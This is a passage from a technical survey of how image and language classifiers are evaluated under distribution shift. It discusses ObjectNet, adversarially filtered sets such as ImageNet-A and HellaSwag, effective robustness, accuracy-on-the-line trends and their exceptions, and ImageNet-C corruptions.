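ObjectNet controls three properties of a picture, but its pictures differ from ImageNet's in many other ways. Borji (2020), in *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet*, notes that the dataset has biases of its own. It consists of movable indoor objects that many people own and that are neither very large nor very small. A result on ObjectNet therefore reveals little about how a classifier handles dogs or mountains. Borji also raised possible problems with the labels, but Taori and colleagues report that a substantial drop remained after Borji accounted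 for them. There is thus good evidence of a large drop, though its exact size depends on the labels and the scoring.

The drop also does not predict how the same classifier would perform in an actual home. Frying pans are often on stoves, so a classifier that uses this clue will benefit from it in most kitchens. ObjectNet is better suited to testing what happens when such clues are missing, as when someone leaves a pan on a bed.

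### The anchor frames as a third case

The anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust are ordinary video frames, which differ from photographs in many ways at once, including motion blur, compression and what people choose to film. They are therefore neither an imitation of ImageNet nor a controlled variation on it.

Because the video sets use broad classes such as "dog", the tester has to score the ImageNet images by the same broad classes. Otherwise, confusing two dog breeds would count as an error on ImageNet but not on the video frames, which would make the drop in accuracy look smaller than it is.

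Broad classes can also fit badly. "Bird" covers many species that ImageNet doesn't include, so part of the drop may come from animals the classifier never saw in training. Taori and colleagues consider the YTBB classes poorly aligned with ImageNet's, and suggest this as one reason why ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on YTBB-Robust less well than on the other three dataset shifts. (They count 24 broad classes and 2,530 images in that set, whereas the original video paper has 22 and 2,030.)

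ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 1,109 anchors, so the margin of error for ResNet-50's accuracy on it is nearly three points either way, compared with about one point on ImageNetV2. A two-point difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and on these anchors could easily be chance, but the same difference on ImageNetV2 would probably be real.

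## Testing on images that a model got wrong

A classifier that is right about 95% of photographs will misclassify only about 375 images in a new test set of 7,500, but people still have to collect and check the rest. Adversarial filtering finds errors with less work, because people need to check only the images that a model got wrong. However, scores on those images depend heavily on which model was used for filtering.

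### How ImageNet-A was made

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, began with 200 ImageNet classes for which a mistake would be glaring, such as confusing a Persian cat with a candle, rather than minor, such as confusing two breeds of terrier. They downloaded pictures of these classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, relying on users' labels and tags.

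Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of every picture. One was fine-tuned on the 200 classes, and the other was an ordinary ImageNet network that could choose only among those 200. The researchers discarded a picture if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, they chose by hand from the shortlist, keeping clear pictures that showed only one of the classes. This left 7,500 images.

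The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The ResNet-50 filter removed the 89% that the model recognised or came close to recognising, which left 8,925. The limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, from which the researchers picked 80 for the test set, about one in a thousand of the original photographs.

Errors on the unaltered pictures in ImageNet-A carry over to other models more readily than errors caused by adversarial perturbations. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations computed for one network mostly affected only networks of the same family. But they found the ImageNet-A pictures hard for every family they tested. Unlike a new collection such as ObjectNet, ImageNet-A includes only pictures that one model got wrong.

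Ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on ImageNet's own pictures of the 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained from scratch scored 2.17%, the deeper ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, scored 28.2%. The researchers estimate that people score about 90%. The new ResNet-50 was not used to filter the images and still misclassified nearly all of them, so most of these errors are not accidents of one training run.

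### Why the results bend

Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the level of random guessing among 200 classes. Above ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

Selection on one model's errors is enough to produce this pattern. If $f$ is the filter model and $g$ is another model, then $g$'s accuracy on the filtered set is

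$$\Pr[g \text{ right} \mid f \text{ wrong}] = 1 - \frac{\Pr[\text{both wrong}]}{\Pr[f \text{ wrong}]}.$$

Suppose a pool has 1,000 pictures, model A gets 100 of them wrong, and researchers keep those 100 as a test set.

| Model | Errors in the pool | Errors shared with A | Accuracy on the pool | Accuracy on the filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, weaker | 200 | 98 | 80% | 2% |
| A, the filter | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
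| B, equally good | 100 | 80 | 90% | 20% |
| D, stronger | 50 | 45 | 95% | 55% |

A and B are equally accurate on the pool, but B leads by 20 points on the filtered set because a fifth of its errors are on pictures that A gets right. If the researchers had filtered with B instead, A would have led by the same amount. C scores almost nothing because it fails on nearly every picture that A fails on. It also fails on 102 others, which the filter removed.

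The steep part of the curve comes from the change in scale. One of A's errors is 0.1% of the pool but 1% of the filtered set, so a model that corrects it gains ten times as much there. D's lead of five points over A on the pool becomes 55 points. If a better model improves only on the pictures that the filter got wrong, the slope is one divided by the filter's error rate. ResNet-50's error rate on ordinary pictures of the 200 classes is probably 10% or less, which would give a slope of at least ten. The comparison is rough because the ImageNet-A pictures come from other websites and the filter also discarded near misses. Even so, a slope of eight or more is about what one would expect from sample selection bias alone, so the bend isn't evidence that later models are unusually robust.

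### SWAG and BERT

Something similar happened with language models. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) is a test of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives the start of a caption and four possible endings. For example, if the caption starts with a woman sitting down at a piano, the right ending is that she sets her fingers on the keys.

A language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each caption. A group of simple classifiers then tried to tell real endings from generated ones by their style, such as their length and choice of words. Over many rounds, the researchers replaced wrong endings that were easy to spot with ones that were harder, until the classifiers did little better than chance. Human workers checked the results. (The filter chose wrong answers, not whole questions, and a program wrote them, so SWAG is a parallel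 to ImageNet-A and not itself a natural shift.)

The best model in the original study scored 59.2%, compared with 85% for one expert and 88% for the majority vote of five workers. Two months later, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported 86.3% for BERT-Large, a new language model. The human scores come from only 100 questions, so the expert's score has a margin of error of about seven points, but BERT-Large had clearly closed most of the gap between models and humans.

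To find out how BERT answered SWAG's questions, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, removed the captions and gave it only the four endings. It scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4%, higher than the best earlier model's score on the intact questions. BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text, using clues that the simple filter classifiers had missed. SWAG had been hard for earlier models, but it did not necessarily require much common sense.

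The researchers then built a new test, HellaSwag, using a better text generator and BERT-Large as the filter. Every model fell below 50%, while people scored 95.6%.

### Where current models stand

ImageNet-A is no longer hard for the best classifiers. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) tested 103 public models on 600 randomly sampled ImageNet-A images. The best model scored 91.5%, about the same as the estimate for people, and ResNet-50 scored lowest. Researchers still use the set, for instance to test vision-language models in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), but strong classifiers now score too high for it to distinguish them well.

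ImageNet-Hard, from 2023, has remained more difficult for models. It contains pictures from seven datasets similar to ImageNet that a version of CLIP misclassified in all 324 crops, which varied in position and zoom. The best of the 103 models Guo tested scored 42.2% on it, and the version of CLIP used for the filtering ranked last.

Guo built a newer filtered set from the pictures in ImageNet's test set that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong, keeping only those that two separate human relabelings confirmed as showing a single, correctly labelled object. This left 444 pictures. A different group of 36 models averaged 44% accuracy on them, with a maximum of 70%. The same models averaged 79% on the full test set.

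The method has also spread to broader tests. Guo lists two 2025 benchmarks, ZeroBench (visual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), among those that only include items that all then-current models failed. Scores at release were therefore low because of how the items were chosen. Later models' scores are more informative, although progress from near zero will look fast for the same reason as it did on ImageNet-A.

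### Filters also collect wrong labels

Selecting the images that a model got wrong keeps mislabelled images at a high rate, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong. According to one of the relabelings that Guo used, 11.1% of the labels in ImageNet's test set are wrong. Guo's counts imply that a ResNet-50 is marked wrong on about 59% of the mislabelled images but only 19% of the correctly labelled ones. Mislabelled images therefore make up 28% of those it is marked wrong on.

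Pictures that pass a stricter filter are more likely to have wrong labels. Among the pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% have a wrong label. Each time the share of pictures that pass the filter halves, the share of wrong labels among them rises by a factor of about 1.4.

In the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, 32% of the pictures have no correct label among the accepted answers. The effect on scores depends on how the labels are corrected. Adding the right classes to the accepted answers raised the best model's accuracy on that half from 62.5% to 70.5%. But when Guo accepted only classes that are in the picture, and left out pictures with no ImageNet class, the model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for right answers previously marked wrong, but lost credit for answers that had matched a wrong label.

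ImageNet-A seems to have avoided most of these label errors. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, checked 200 of its pictures and marked 60 as unclear. Of the rest, 10% had wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. When Guo ran a similar ResNet-50 filter on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with no manual selection afterwards, 24% of the pictures it kept had wrong labels. Hendrycks and colleagues spent months choosing pictures by hand, which probably explains ImageNet-A's lower error rate. The evidence is limited, though, because so many of the pictures were unclear.

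### Shared weaknesses and unfair comparisons

The best argument for filtered sets is that other models often share the filter model's errors. After looking at tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues described several causes of these errors. Networks associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels, and they rely too much on colour and texture. The predicted label for one swimming alligator changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel, depending on the video frame. A random sample of photographs would contain few such cases, but filtering with a network that needs little compute found many.

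These weaknesses were also hard to remove by training. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 80% of ImageNet-A still scored below 2% on the rest. Developers can learn a lot from such a set about what kinds of pictures models get wrong.

Comparing models is harder. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language tests with each of 18 models. For each model, they trained many weak classifiers on its internal features and removed the questions that these classifiers usually got right. Stronger filters generally lowered every model's scores. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter.

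However, the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Almost every model fell several places when the filter was built on the same pretrained network as the model, and none rose. Some of this instability may be noise, since models with similar scores near chance can change places over a few questions. But noise doesn't explain why the models that shared the filter's network consistently ranked lower. Human annotators also agreed less often on the filtered questions, so the comparisons depended heavily on disputed answers.

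HellaSwag is a partial counterexample. Its filter model, BERT-Large, still had the highest score, at 47.3%, compared with 41.7% for the next best model. A filter model can evidently rank first if it is much better than its competitors, but its lead would be a poor estimate of how much better it is.

Another objection, raised in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021), is that filtering can remove whole skills from a test because the filter model has already mastered them. If ResNet-50 recognises every clear portrait of a retriever, ImageNet-A will contain none. A later model could then get worse at recognising these portraits without scoring lower on ImageNet-A.

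Filtered sets are therefore good for finding kinds of error that models share, but bad for estimating how often those errors occur. A classifier that scores 2% on ImageNet-A won't necessarily fail on 98% of the photographs people take of dragonflies.

### Reporting results on filtered sets

A report should name the filter model and describe its settings. In Guo's rerun of the ImageNet-A filter, the filter kept 2.3% of images when ResNet-50 could choose among 200 classes, and 6.9% when it could choose among all 1,000. Guo also recommends that dataset builders run their filter on a relabelled dataset and publish the share of wrong labels among the images it keeps.

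Rankings should leave out the filter model and its close relatives, including retrained copies and models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. Phang and colleagues likewise advise against using the filter model to measure a set's difficulty. The excluded models' scores can still appear in a separate row, as a check on how strongly the selection affected them.

The trend needs to be fitted separately on each side of the filter model's accuracy, as in Taori and colleagues' plot. Otherwise, effective robustness calculated from it will be misleading. Suppose five ordinary models score 70%, 80%, 90%, 92% and 94% on the standard test set, and 1%, 1%, 1%, 20% and 40% on a set filtered with the third model. A straight line fitted to all five predicts about 18% for the third model and 23% for the fifth. The third then appears to be 17 points less robust than expected and the fifth 17 points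 more robust, although both follow the pattern that the filter created.

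## Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

Suppose model A scores 80% on a standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Taori and colleagues use this example to show why robustness needs its own measure. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted set, but that may be only because it is a better classifier in general. A's accuracy drops less, by 5 points rather than 14, but a classifier that guesses at random on both sets would show no drop at all. A more informative measure compares a model's accuracy under the shift with that of other models that have the same standard accuracy.

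### Effective and relative robustness

Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's actual and expected accuracy on the shifted set:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

To estimate $\beta$, Taori and colleagues use standard models, which are trained only on ImageNet and without any method intended to improve robustness. They convert each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fit a line that predicts a model's logit on the shifted test set from its logit on the standard test set. To find $\rho$ for a new model, they use the line to predict its logit on the shifted test set, convert that to an accuracy, and subtract it from the model's actual accuracy on that test set.

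An invented fit shows how this works:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1) - 0.6.$$

Subtracting 0.6 from a logit multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55. Model A's odds on the standard set are 4 to 1, so its expected odds on the shifted set are about 2.2 to 1, or 68.7% accuracy. It scored 75%, so its $\rho$ is +6.3 points. Model B's odds on the standard set are 9 to 1, so its expected odds on the shifted set are about 4.9 to 1, or 83.2% accuracy. It scored 76%, so its $\rho$ is −7.2 points. A is more robust than expected and B is less robust than expected, even though B got more of the shifted images right.

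A high $\rho$ doesn't make a method useful, because the method may raise $\rho$ while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ with the model $f$ from which someone made it:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Suppose $f$ scores 80% and 68.7%, exactly on the invented baseline, and three different interventions change it as follows.

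| Intervention | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | $\rho$ | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 55% | 45.2% | +9.8 | −13.7 |
| Q | 90% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 0 | +14.5 |
| R | 80% | 75% | 68.7% | +6.3 | +6.3 |

P has the highest effective robustness, but it is less accurate on shifted images than the original model. Many adversarially trained networks show this pattern on video frames. Q is more accurate under the shift than the original model, but any other model with 90% standard accuracy would be expected to show the same gain. Only R has positive effective robustness and is also more accurate under the shift than the model it came from. Cases like P and Q are why Taori and colleagues require both measures to be positive. Q is still the best choice for a developer who only wants the highest accuracy on the shifted images.

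The two measures are related by

$$\tau(f') = \big[\rho(f')-\rho(f)\big] + \big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f'))-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in effective robustness, and the second is the change expected from the new standard accuracy. For P, they are +9.8 and −23.5 points.

### Why the fit uses logits, and how uncertain it is

Equal gains in percentage points don't represent equal progress. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of the errors. On the logit scale, the first gain is 0.04 and the second is 0.70. A straight line fitted to raw percentages can also predict accuracies above 100%, which a line fitted to logits cannot. Taori and colleagues chose the logit mainly because it gave the best linear fits.

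The researchers estimate the line's uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw a random sample of the standard models with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, then refit the line, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting lines form a band around the original, which shows how much the line depends on which models were included. The band is probably somewhat too narrow, because the set includes many closely related models, such as ResNets of different depths, and the bootstrap treats them as independent.

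### The testbed

The 204 models come mostly from public collections. They include 78 standard models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, and 86 with a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training, special data augmentation or a blurring step added to the network. Another 30 used substantially more training data than standard ImageNet. (These counts leave ten models unaccounted for.)

The 213 test conditions cover the natural and synthetic shifts described earlier. The researchers tested most corruptions both on images altered in memory and on altered images saved to disk, because saving a picture as a JPEG can change a model's accuracy. For most models, they ran the attacks on only a tenth of the images to save computation. The testbed contains about a billion predictions.

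Standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well on the four dataset shifts. The $r^2$ of a linear fit is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy (in logits) that the line explains.

| Shifted test set | $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust anchors | 0.83 |

Even with an $r^2$ of 0.95, models can fall noticeably above or below the line. If the logits of their shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5, their typical distance from the line is about 0.11, which is nearly three percentage points for a model near 50% accuracy. A $\rho$ of +3 would then be unremarkable.

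The scatter is smaller on ImageNetV2, but not zero. Standard models should have a $\rho$ near 0 by construction, and their values range from about −0.9 to +1.0. Three ResNet-50s from different sources, all trained ordinarily and about 76% accurate on ImageNet, have values of −0.77, −0.36 and +0.31. Someone who applied a new method to the first and compared the result with the third could mistake this difference for an effect of the method. The highest $\rho$ of any model in the testbed on ImageNetV2 was 2.1 points.

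### How widely the linear trend holds

Effective robustness is useful only if standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy for ordinary models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this holds on more than 3,000 models and a wider range of tasks. It used the probit instead of the logit, which has nearly the same shape. The probit replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left.

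| Training data | Shifted test set | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, which uses ImageNet pictures | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
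| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

The models included neural networks and much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. All of them followed the same line on CIFAR-10.2. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the data moved it along the line but not off it.

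This regularity goes well beyond what earlier theory guaranteed. Classical results bound the difference between the two accuracies by a distance between the distributions:

$$|\mathrm{acc}_1(f)-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)| \le d(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}').$$

If the distance is 0.15, a model with 80% standard accuracy could score between 65% and 95% on the shifted set. In practice, the models lose a substantial and predictable amount of accuracy.

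*Agreement-on-the-Line*, a 2022 study of pairs of neural networks, found that where accuracies follow a line, the share of images on which two networks give the same answer also follows nearly the same line. Measuring this agreement requires no labels, so developers can use it to estimate accuracy on unlabelled shifted data.

### Why accuracies might fall on a line

One explanation for the linear trend is that models make similar mistakes. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) assume that two models agree more often than their accuracies alone would imply, and prove that a linear trend must then occur unless the shift is large. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) summarise the argument as having two conditions in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. The same images must be about as likely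 in both distributions, and a weaker model must rarely be right about an image that a stronger one gets wrong.

An extreme case shows why it matters that models make similar mistakes. If the same images were hard for every model, a better model would correctly classify every image that a worse one does, plus others.

| Difficulty | Share of standard set | Share of shifted set |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 35% |
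| Medium | 25% | 25% |
| Hard | 15% | 20% |
| Very hard | 10% | 20% |

A model that gets the easy and medium images right scores 75% on the standard test set and 60% on the shifted one. A model that also gets the hard images right scores 90% and 80%. Standard accuracy therefore determines shifted accuracy, whatever the model's design. To break this pattern, a model would have to get some hard images right while failing on easier ones. The example explains why there is a single curve, but not why it should be a straight line on a logit or probit scale.

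Miller and colleagues offer a second explanation, which does produce a straight line. They consider two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions with centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right),$$

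where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The shift changes the centre to $a\mu+b\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread to $c\sigma$. The accuracy becomes

$$\mathrm{acc}_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a\,\theta^\top\mu + b\,\theta^\top\Delta}{c\,\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right).$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. The term with $\Delta$ is therefore close to zero, which leaves

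$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) \approx \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1).$$

This is a straight line on probit axes. If $a/c=0.7$, a classifier with 80% standard accuracy should score about 72% after the shift, and one with 90% should score about 82%. With $b=0.5$, $c=\sigma=1$ and 100,000 dimensions, a given classifier's probit value differs from the line by at most 0.004 with 95% probability.

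The trend should break when the derivation's assumptions fail. The random direction $\Delta$ must be independent of the classifier, so an adversary who picks $\Delta$ after seeing the models can make accuracies vary widely. A model pretrained on other data may have learned something about $\Delta$ and end up above the line. The trend also breaks if the shift changes the shape of the clouds, for example when equal noise is added in all directions to data that vary more in some directions than in others.

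Miller and colleagues checked the last prediction on CIFAR-10. $R^2$ was 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.93 with noise of similar strength that varied in the same directions as the images. This supports the theory, although real images aren't Gaussian and neural networks aren't linear classifiers. The theory also doesn't predict which newly collected test sets will show a trend.

### Weak and reversed trends

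Camelyon17 is a clear exception. It consists of images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that their models with about 95% standard accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Neither averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation, but strong data augmentation reduced it. One possible cause is that many images come from the same slides and resemble each other, so the test set contains less independent information than its size suggests.

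On the wildlife photographs, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift followed a different line for models pretrained on ImageNet than for models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints may help with cameras in new positions. On satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead, pretraining raised both accuracies, but the models stayed on the same line as those trained from scratch.

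Teney and colleagues found the opposite trend. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, to get 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, versions with higher standard accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in standard accuracy were small, so they also used a training method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. This produced a wider range of accuracies and made the decline much clearer.

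Teney and colleagues then plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes, combining all ten networks. The declines disappeared, and the points formed a nearly vertical band. An earlier study had reported a similar band and no reversed trends. They conclude that comparing finished models of different designs can hide a trade-off that occurs within each model during training.

Four of five further datasets the researchers tried also showed reversals. One contained abstracts of scientific papers from different periods, which a language model had to sort into 172 subjects. Another, Waterbirds, is artificial, with a link between birds and backgrounds that flips in the test set. Developers who always keep the version with the best standard accuracy will therefore sometimes discard the one that would do best after a shift. The researchers went looking for such cases, so their results don't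 show how often this happens.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels can also cause a reversal when combined with nuisance features, which have no real connection to the class. A model that fits a mislabelled training picture may do so by using an irrelevant detail. This causes few errors while such details keep their usual distribution, but it can cause many once that distribution changes. They prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on shifted data under such conditions.

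### Whether the trend can hide shortcuts

A spurious correlation is an association that helps a model on its training data but may not hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows, which usually appear on grass in photos, and camels, which appear on sand. In the linear trend, models with higher standard accuracy also do better under shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this trend may reveal a flaw in the test sets rather than show that spurious correlations do little harm.

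Suppose two classifiers recognise 80% of animals by shape. For the rest, the first guesses between cow and camel, and the second relies on the background. The first classifier scores 90% on any test set. The second one's score depends on how often the background matches the animal:

| Backgrounds that match the animal | Shape and guessing | Shape and background |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (standard set) | 90% | 98% |
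| 70% | 90% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% |

If the background matches the label in 70% of the shifted set, the classifier that uses the shortcut is better on both sets. A plot of many such models would show the usual rising trend, even though this classifier lost four points because of its shortcut. The classifier without the shortcut would score higher only on a test set in which the background is usually misleading.

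Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift can reveal a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and show that the strong positive trend between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift should then disappear. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show this trend, so they consider those benchmarks unsuitable for testing methods meant to remove spurious correlations. In the paper's 2026 version, they list the few datasets that meet the conditions and suggest looking for more where an outside event, such as a pandemic, has changed the usual associations.

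The criticism applies to a particular use of these benchmarks. A company whose customers take pictures much like ObjectNet's would still want to know how models do on ObjectNet, whatever the trend. But a method that removes a shortcut could have a negative $\rho$ on such a set, because the shortcut still leads to the right answer more often than not.

A rising trend for a whole test set can also hide falling trends in parts of it. Suppose half of a shifted set consists of clear pictures and half of dim ones. One model scores 60% on each half, and another with higher standard accuracy scores 90% on the clear pictures and 50% on the dim ones. The second model's overall accuracy is ten points higher, at 70%, but its accuracy on the dim pictures is ten points lower.

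Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to find such groups. They tested several hundred to several thousand models and recorded which images each one got right. A program then selected a given number of images, adjusting the selection step by step to make the correlation between the models' standard accuracy and their accuracy on those images as negative as possible. The researchers checked the result on models not used in the selection. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

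| Shifted data | Images or texts | Largest subset with a reversed trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Objects from another dataset (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Wildlife camera | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was +0.86 over the full set and −0.60 over the selected 77%. The selected wildlife photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the rejected ones more often showed centred animals in daylight. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversals, because the correlation was close to zero for the images that models most often got wrong and strongly positive for random selections.

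Since the program searched for a reversal, finding one is less surprising than it would be in a group chosen beforehand. Testing on separate models guards against flukes among the models, but not among the images, which were the same in both steps. A correlation of −0.3 is also weak, accounting for only 9% of the variation, so the sizes in the table are generous. The chest X-ray result is much stronger. The researchers also softened their wording between the preprint, which calls the overall trend "often an artifact" of pooling, and the published abstract, which says it "can be" one.

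### How the baseline affects $\rho$

One can fit a line to any set of points, and so calculate $\rho$ even when there is no meaningful trend. If models with 95% standard accuracy score anywhere from 50% to 95% after a shift, as on Camelyon17, the line might predict 75%. A network that scored 90% would have a $\rho$ of +15, but another training run of the same network might have a $\rho$ of −15. In that case $\rho$ mostly reflects chance or unmeasured differences between models.

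Effective robustness has a different problem when the trend is falling, so that models with higher standard accuracy have lower shifted accuracy. Suppose three ordinary models score 80%, 85% and 90% on the standard set, and 70%, 65% and 60% on the shifted one. All three lie on the line, so all have a $\rho$ of 0, although the third is the worst choice for shifted data. Because $\rho$ measures only the distance from the trend, it doesn't show that the usual way of improving a model makes the drop in accuracy larger. The shifted accuracy itself, along with $\tau$ for any intervention, is more informative here.

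A model's $\rho$ also depends on which reference models set the baseline. Taori and colleagues warn that the baseline for other shifts may depend on properties such as a model's architecture. For example, a model that scores 85% on the original test set and 80% on the shifted one has an expected accuracy of 75.7% under the invented baseline used for A and B, so its $\rho$ is +4.3. If the baseline instead comes from a second group of models that follows a parallel line, with an intercept of −0.3 rather than −0.6, the expected accuracy is 80.8% and $\rho$ is −0.8. The same choice arises with the wildlife photographs, where a pretrained model could look robust compared with models trained from scratch but ordinary compared with other pretrained models. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the first measures the benefit of pretraining.

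The scale of the axes has its largest effect beyond the range of the reference models. Suppose the invented logit relation holds exactly, and the reference models have standard accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. A new model that follows the same relation scores 95% and 91.2%. Fitting the reference models on different scales gives different answers for it:

| Scale used for the fit | Expected shifted accuracy | $\rho$ of the new model |
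|---|---|---|
| Logit | 91.2% | 0 |
| Probit | 90.6% | +0.6 |
| Raw percentages | 86.1% | +5.1 |

Using the raw scale creates five points of apparent robustness where there is none. The difference between logit and probit is much smaller but still matters when the effects are only one or two points. The most accurate model in Taori and colleagues' testbed scored 88.3% on ImageNet, 3.6 points above the best standard model, so its $\rho$ depends partly on extrapolating beyond the standard models.

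For some tasks, accuracy is the wrong quantity to plot. *Data Curation Matters*, a 2025 study of models trained on tables of data, also plots macro F1, the equally weighted average of a score for each class based on its false alarms and missed cases. If 95% of cases are negative, a model that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 95% but a macro F1 of only 0.49. If several models always answered "no", their accuracies would lie on a neat line whenever the share of negative cases changed, even though none of them had learned anything about the task.

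## Whether corruptions and attacks predict natural robustness

Calculating ρ on a natural shift requires researchers to find new images and check their labels. Corruptions are easier to test because a program can blur all 50,000 ImageNet test images in one run, and the old labels still apply. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) lists face recognition, object detection and traffic signs among the fields where researchers use corruptions as an easier substitute for natural test sets. The substitute works only if the models that are most robust to altered images are also most robust to unaltered images from new sources. Whether they are depends on the kind of natural shift and on how the models became robust to the alterations.

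### Corruptions and stylised images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard collection of corruptions, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They altered ImageNet's test images in 15 ways, at five severities each, which gives 75 versions of every image.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Poor light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
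| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A badly focused lens, a textured window, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, mist, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG | Flat or harsh lighting, local stretching, enlarged small pictures, compression |

Where possible, the program varies the effect between pictures, for instance by generating a new fog pattern each time. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, or at least to report doing so. A network trained on one kind of blur does well on that kind, but often doesn't improve on others.

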